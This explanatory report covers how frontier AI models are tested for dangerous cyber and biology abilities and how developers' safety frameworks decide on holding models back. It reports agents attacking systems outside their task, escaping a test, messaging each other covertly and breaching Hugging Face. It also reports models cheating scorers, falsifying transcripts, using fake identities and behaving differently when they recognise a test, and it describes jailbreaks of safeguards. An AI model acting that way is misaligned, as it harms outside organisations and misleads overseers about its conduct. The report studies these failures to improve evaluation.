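Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. But a real company could be easier to attack in other ways. Zero Energy had none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in real networks, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh said it may be more secure than many of those networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's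 Offensive Capabilities*.

Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, but he warns that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a reason to take that warning seriously. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on tests of evasion, 52%, was almost unchanged. Its ability to break into systems may therefore have improved more than its ability to avoid detection, which matters more against a company that monitors its network closely.

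### A randomized trial in the laboratory

The network tests measure what a model can do alone. To find out whether a model helps a person, researchers need a comparison group. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI so that the groups don't differ systematically in skill or motivation.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The team registered its design and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterward, and independent judges assessed the outcomes.

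In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed it in the AI group and five in the internet group. Counts this small are compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by almost 80% or nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many participants in total as this one had.

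Hong and colleagues later estimated the effect on individual tasks, which more people completed. Their central estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a reduction of about a quarter, no difference, and a doubling of the chance of success. A report that the trial found no clear benefit and a report of a 40% improvement can therefore describe the same data.

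The difference matters more when a harmful project requires several tasks in a row. Suppose it requires three, each with a low chance of success, and AI multiplies each chance by the same factor. If the factor is 1.4, the chance of completing all three rises about 2.7-fold. At the bottom of the interval, that chance falls to about two-fifths of what it was, and at the top it rises about 18-fold. An official using the trial to estimate the danger would therefore have a very wide range to consider.

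A strong positive result in a trial like this would be the most direct evidence of marginal risk, because the comparison group already has the internet. The trial still wouldn't test obstacles such as obtaining regulated materials and avoiding the police. A result near zero is reassuring only if the trial is large enough to detect a worrying effect and its participants try as hard as a real attacker would. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 95% of the AI group failed to complete the sequence. This is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made difficult laboratory work easy for novices, but it can't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success.

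### Computer-based trials and newer models

Novices gained much more from AI in a trial that required no laboratory work. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts with only the internet were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

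The two trials' results are compatible. A novice at a computer can submit an answer that the model worked out, but in a laboratory she also has to carry out the procedure and notice when something has gone wrong. If most novices fail because they lack practical skill, a model could greatly improve their written answers but help them only slightly in the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices were failing to use the models' full capabilities or were overriding good advice. Real-world uplift could therefore grow without any new model, as users become more skilled.

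No public laboratory trial with a 2026 model seems to have appeared yet. Trials take time to recruit for, run and analyze, and developers release new models without waiting for the results. Hong and colleagues published their trial of mid-2025 models in February 2026. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it announced Mythos Preview two months after the trial was published. Also in February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would more than triple in the eight months between mid-2025 and the trial's publication. Nobody has shown that models' ability to help with laboratory work improves as quickly, but a regulator who relies on the trial to judge newer models has to assume that it improves more slowly.

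Simulated networks are faster to use, since a run takes hours or days, but they can take months to build, and Zero Energy may already be too easy to rank the next generation of models. Testers can shorten the delay in trials with human participants by preparing the design, laboratory and participants in advance and repeating the trial with each major model. This would be expensive, and each round would need several hundred people to detect a doubling of a low success rate.

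### Attempts to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has trained or programmed it to refuse. AISI's testers look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden requests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

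If testers need a long time to break a safeguard, an unskilled person acting alone will probably fail. The result is less reassuring about skilled groups, who can easily spare a few hours, or about anyone who can copy a published jailbreak. If testers break the safeguard quickly, officials should treat the model's dangerous abilities as available to most users. A weak safeguard does little harm if the model has no such abilities.

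Testers can't assume that a safeguard will work as well next year as it does now. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company tests new models against jailbreaks that testers found earlier and uses automated attackers to search for new ones. Retesting with old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses are still fixed, but a determined attacker will look for others.

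Ordinary users may not need a jailbreak. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. This suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of novices working on biosecurity-related problems. It doesn't show that safeguards failed nine times in ten, because much of that information may be harmless by itself.

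For open-weight models, tests with the safeguards turned off are the better guide to their risks, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and on that basis Haigh expects some with cyber abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. One possible protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins and found it effective, but warned that further training might restore what the developer had left out.

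### What models do unasked

In the tests described so far, someone wants the model to do something dangerous. To judge the risk of losing control of a model, testers also need to see what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give a model the role of research assistant at a simulated AI company and check whether it sabotages safety research. They also test whether it can tell an evaluation from real use.

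A more direct warning came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents took sustained, unrequested action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test, according to AISI. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could find their own tools.

AISI then studied similar behavior in a full simulation, where no attack could reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI ran the tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release, with the classifiers meant to block such behavior turned off.

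Ambiguous instructions explain only part of the result. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated outside targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

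By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The two findings can both be correct, because OpenAI looked at everyday programming work, while AISI looked at security tests in which a model already has a reason to attack something. AISI also counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could have a higher count partly because its attacks fail less often. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unrequested attack activity more often. OpenAI's comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to let the model write ordinary software, and AISI's is more relevant to deciding whether to give it hacking tools.

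A high rate in such a test shows that the model will misbehave under conditions that an operator might create. It does not predict how often the model will do so in actual use, where the filters are on and most tasks give it no reason to. A low rate is hard to interpret because serious misbehavior may be rare. If a model attacked something once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 100 runs would miss it about 99% of the time, yet a million tasks would produce about 100 attacks.

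AISI says the main limitation of its September result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of them. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Other models have already done something comparable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

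AISI used its knowledge of earlier incidents to assess GPT-6 Astra. This approach helps testers find failures that resemble past ones, but AISI has no comparable method for failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls finding those failures an "urgent and open technical question".

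## Why can a model pass its tests and still be dangerous?

A model passes a safety test when testers look for a dangerous ability or behavior and don't find it. The model may be safe, but a dangerous model can also pass if the testers give it too little time or score something other than the ability they care about. It can also pass if it recognizes the test and behaves differently, or if its failures are too rare to show up in a few hundred runs. In 2026, some tests also harmed outsiders while they were running.

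### Testers may not bring out a model's full ability

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Testers can let the model run longer, give it tools, allow several attempts or tell it whether an answer was right, and all of these choices affect the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one testing setup if it leaves out these choices.

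In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how models' scores change when testers at AISI give them far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points, but the sample had only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two problems. On the software engineering and medical benchmarks, the extra tokens added at most slightly more than one point.

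The cyber results matter most for catastrophic misuse. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, as Mythos Preview was on The Last Ones, so their scores are minimums. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A tester who uses the same small budget every year may therefore underestimate progress.

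Feedback also makes a large difference on some benchmarks. When models could keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam and learned each time whether they were right, their success rate doubled from the first answer to the last. Without the feedback it rose by about 40%. A hacker gets this kind of feedback because he can see whether he has broken in, so a test that allows one attempt is likely to understate the danger from hacking. The error may be smaller for laboratory work, where each attempt takes days and a failure often has no obvious cause.

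### A score can measure the wrong thing

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the ability testers want to measure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reports that some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow the required attack. If all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, a model that solved every possible task would score only 78%, and an official might wrongly conclude that it still had much to learn.

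ExploitGym scores could also be too high. OpenAI's agents worked out how to produce the codes without exploiting the flaws. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a model had obtained its code, so a model could have passed this way. That would be evidence that the model could beat the scorer, which is worrying for other reasons, but not that it could attack the software.

Cheating had an even larger effect on METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

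| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but this may understate ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

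METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

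METR's tasks are also too short for the best models. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If those five are treated as a random sample of long tasks, a model that solved all of them could still have a true success rate as low as 48% on such tasks, so even a perfect result would not establish that the model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours. An official who wanted to know when a model could do a month of work unaided would get little warning from these tasks.

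### Some models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

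Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real sessions, but a model may not use this ability unless someone asks. Asking could make a model suspicious, and the model could answer dishonestly. Small differences between models mean little, because the results depended partly on which model had produced the real sessions. Sessions with Claude models looked more genuine to every judge.

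Models sometimes mention being tested without anyone asking. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates miss any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Experiments also cited by Li and colleagues give better evidence that recognition affects behavior. In these, researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with being tested.

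A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. It might refuse a dangerous request if it thinks the test is about ethics but comply if it thinks the test is about skill. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of reasoning about a test have different effects, so the overall rate of awareness is a poor guide to safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

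An invented example shows how much evaluation awareness could weaken the evidence from a passing result. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models pass a behavior test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones pass it 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But if dangerous models recognize the test and therefore pass 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

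METR applies similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed this, because it suggests the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehavior, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

METR's worry depends on how a model's behavior improved, so it does not treat all good behavior as a warning. OpenAI refrains from training its models to produce harmless-looking written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. If a company did train a model to do this, cleaner reasoning would be much weaker evidence of better behavior.

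### Tests that harmed outsiders

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test on ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. About 1,200 agents still found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical account. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the breach.

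METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated and concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had the correct code but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so the attack could not improve their scores. Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

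Training and faulty tasks both contributed to the breach. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that sophisticated cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had reinforced it. In May, agents in training had already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials that they found online.

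OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI identified the link between its agents and the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

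The outside investigation also had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyze it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that any important removals are noted there. The team found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for any test that relies on transcripts to show what a model did.

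After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

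The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued its attack after recognizing that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
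- A newer research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it recognized that the company was real.

In these incidents, the models attacked real organizations partly because they mistook reality for a test. Testers usually worry about evaluation awareness for a different reason, which is that a model might behave well only during tests. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, and says that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. Both judgments are the company's own, and it was still arranging an outside review with METR when it published them. It also warns that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

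The AISI cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organizations took place in late July, with seven models and 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions but says the agents came close to succeeding in several cases. A second independent tester reported further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

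Some of AISI's instructions were faulty and led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its intended limits. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behavior, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI can't yet tell when the agents recognized that their actions were real.

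These incidents show that making a test more accurate can make it less safe. Testers turn off filters, allow internet access and let models reason for a long time because a more restricted test could understate a model's ability. Each of these choices also makes the test more dangerous if something goes wrong. The agents that drove the Hugging Face attack, for example, used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. AISI now plans to monitor such tests in real time and to allow internet access only when testers can justify it. Tighter limits should prevent some harm, but they may also hide what a model could do for an attacker who doesn't face them.

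### How many clean runs are enough?

The six runs Anthropic identified were about one in every 23,500. A reviewer picking runs at random would have had to check about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Testers who have seen no failures need to know how high the failure rate could still be. If each run independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with *n* clean runs is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

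After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. If the developer then changed the model, the earlier results might no longer apply. Real use would supply millions of runs much sooner, but any failures would affect real people.

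The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each and the model behaves the same way on every repeat, they learn about as much as they would from 30 runs. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, compared with about 1% for 300 independent runs. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same test scenario, which suggests that failures do cluster this way.

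Test runs must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind that testers never thought to include, and the model fails at 1% of those. It would fail 100 times in a million uses, even if it had passed all 3 million tests of other kinds. The incidents of 2026 show how much conditions can matter. Agents acted outside their limits in about 8% of AISI's runs and 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The two organizations used different models and tasks and counted different things, so neither figure is a general failure rate for frontier AI.

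Testers can find rare failures faster by creating conditions that make them more likely, such as very hard tasks. Developers can learn from these failures what to fix, but not how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

### What a test can still establish

When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability in a test, the result is strong evidence of danger. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network in all 12 runs. Neither weak elicitation nor deliberate underperformance could explain that result, because both make a model look less capable than it is. A skeptic would have to show that the model cheated or that the network was much easier to attack than a real one, and testers can investigate both.

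A clean result is weaker evidence, but some clean results are much more reassuring than others. A model that fails early in an attack, and stops improving long before it runs out of tokens, probably lacks the ability to finish. McFadyen and colleagues think this is what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The result is much less reassuring if a model completes most of the steps before running out of tokens, because a slightly better attempt might succeed.

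A test showing that a model behaves well is harder to rely on than one showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, because a capable model might misbehave only when it doesn't expect anyone to notice. Outside testers can do little about this if they see only the finished model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR thinks testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model that seems better behaved has only become better at evading the company's monitoring.

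## How do developers decide whether to hold a model back?

Many developers have published rules in advance, in documents known as frontier safety frameworks, because a developer that waits for an alarming test result will have to decide how to respond under pressure, with an expensive model ready to sell and competitors close behind. The frameworks consist mainly of conditional commitments, in which the developer promises to apply certain safeguards before going further if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

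Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a complete commitment pairs a measurable level of danger with a measurable level of protection. Most real commitments are much vaguer. Under a complete one, a developer might promise that if a model solves half of a set of virology problems, its filters will stop 99 of every 100 attempts by skilled testers to get help with such problems. If the developer can't reach that level of protection, it should pause development or release until it can.

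### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for four kinds of model:

- models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind
- models that could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons of this kind, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19
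- models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors
- models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, especially research on AI

For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and it says it can't commit to following them alone. At the research threshold, for instance, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither a leading state's hackers nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log and monitor all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish what it finds.

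Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it depends largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two main levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before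 it reaches the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and bases them on the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes the February 2025 version of the company's framework, under which a model that has reached a threshold can go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts a structured argument that it is safe. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists three internal councils that could approve the company's response.

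| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known weapons, new weapons, sabotage, automated research | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with an advisory group and a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| If safeguards are missing | Must delay only while clearly ahead of competitors | No release at High, no unprotected development at Critical | No general release |

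Each company decides internally whether to hold a model back, and a delay would cost it money. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that pledge on February 24, 2026, in a revision that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant update yet.

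Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

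Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls to about 3.9%, provided the others don't become more dangerous. For the pause to leave the world no safer, as this argument requires, the loss of that company's research and influence would have to raise each remaining company's risk to at least about 1.25%. That could happen, particularly if the company that stopped had been much safer than the rest. But the argument depends on the size of these effects, and Collman and colleagues complained in 2025 that Anthropic had published no estimate of whether its work reduces risk overall.

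Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation: when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so this situation may rarely arise. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

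Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently, but objects that Anthropic now relies on whatever arguments it finds reasonable.

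A promise that a company can withdraw still has some value, because the company loses trust if it withdraws the promise publicly. But a company is most tempted to withdraw it when a pause would be most expensive, which may also be when the model is most capable.

### Demonstrated danger and danger nobody can rule out

Test results are often unclear, so a conditional commitment also needs a standard of proof. A developer can apply the safeguards only when it has shown that a model crossed the threshold, or it can apply them whenever it can't rule out that the model did.

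Suppose 100 models have inconclusive test results, and 20 of them are past the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only after a model is shown to be past the threshold leaves those 20 without them, while a company that adds safeguards whenever results are inconclusive also puts them on the 80 models that don't need them. The second policy is better if a missing safeguard does, on average, more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary one. This is plausible for a filter that occasionally inconveniences biologists, but less so for a long halt in training.

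OpenAI has repeatedly acted without being certain how dangerous a model was. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity risk in February 2026. On August 7, 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By August 18 it had "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On September 1 it designated the model Critical.

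OpenAI didn't wait for proof before tightening its controls on Astra, which it did more than three weeks before the designation. It began releasing the model two days after the designation but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Even the highest threshold therefore didn't prevent the model's release, though it did change the conditions.

Acting on doubt has a drawback, because as models improve, developers may eventually be unable to rule out that a model has crossed any given threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so this safeguard no longer depended on a disputed yes-or-no answer.

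Anthropic's current research threshold also allows it to act on a forecast. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double pace would multiply them by 81.

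On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), who quotes the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress.

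Anthropic's models may have met the threshold months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had to treat the threshold as met whenever it couldn't rule that out, METR's finding suggests it should have done so in July.

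Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, but forecasts let a company act earlier. However, Anthropic withheld some of the relevant forecasts, so outsiders can't check them. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies speed up too.

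### Safety cases

A developer can agree to go ahead only when it has a good enough argument that doing so is safe, instead of fixing every safeguard in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing and deploying a model.

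Safety cases for AI usually rely on three kinds of argument, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For each argument, the developer bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer can examine the steps one by one.

The weak point of a safety case is that small doubts add up. Suppose the case needs five independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95% certain of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of catastrophe, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is wrong. To be 95% certain of the whole case, the developer would have to be about 99% certain of each claim. If the claims aren't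 independent, 95% certainty in each means the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Some claims in a risk assessment serve as backups, covering the possibility that another claim is wrong. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its assessment of misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies, on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Another is that even if it exists, something is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. In an invented example, if there were a 5% chance of such misalignment and a 40% chance that the protections then failed, the chance of both would be 2%.

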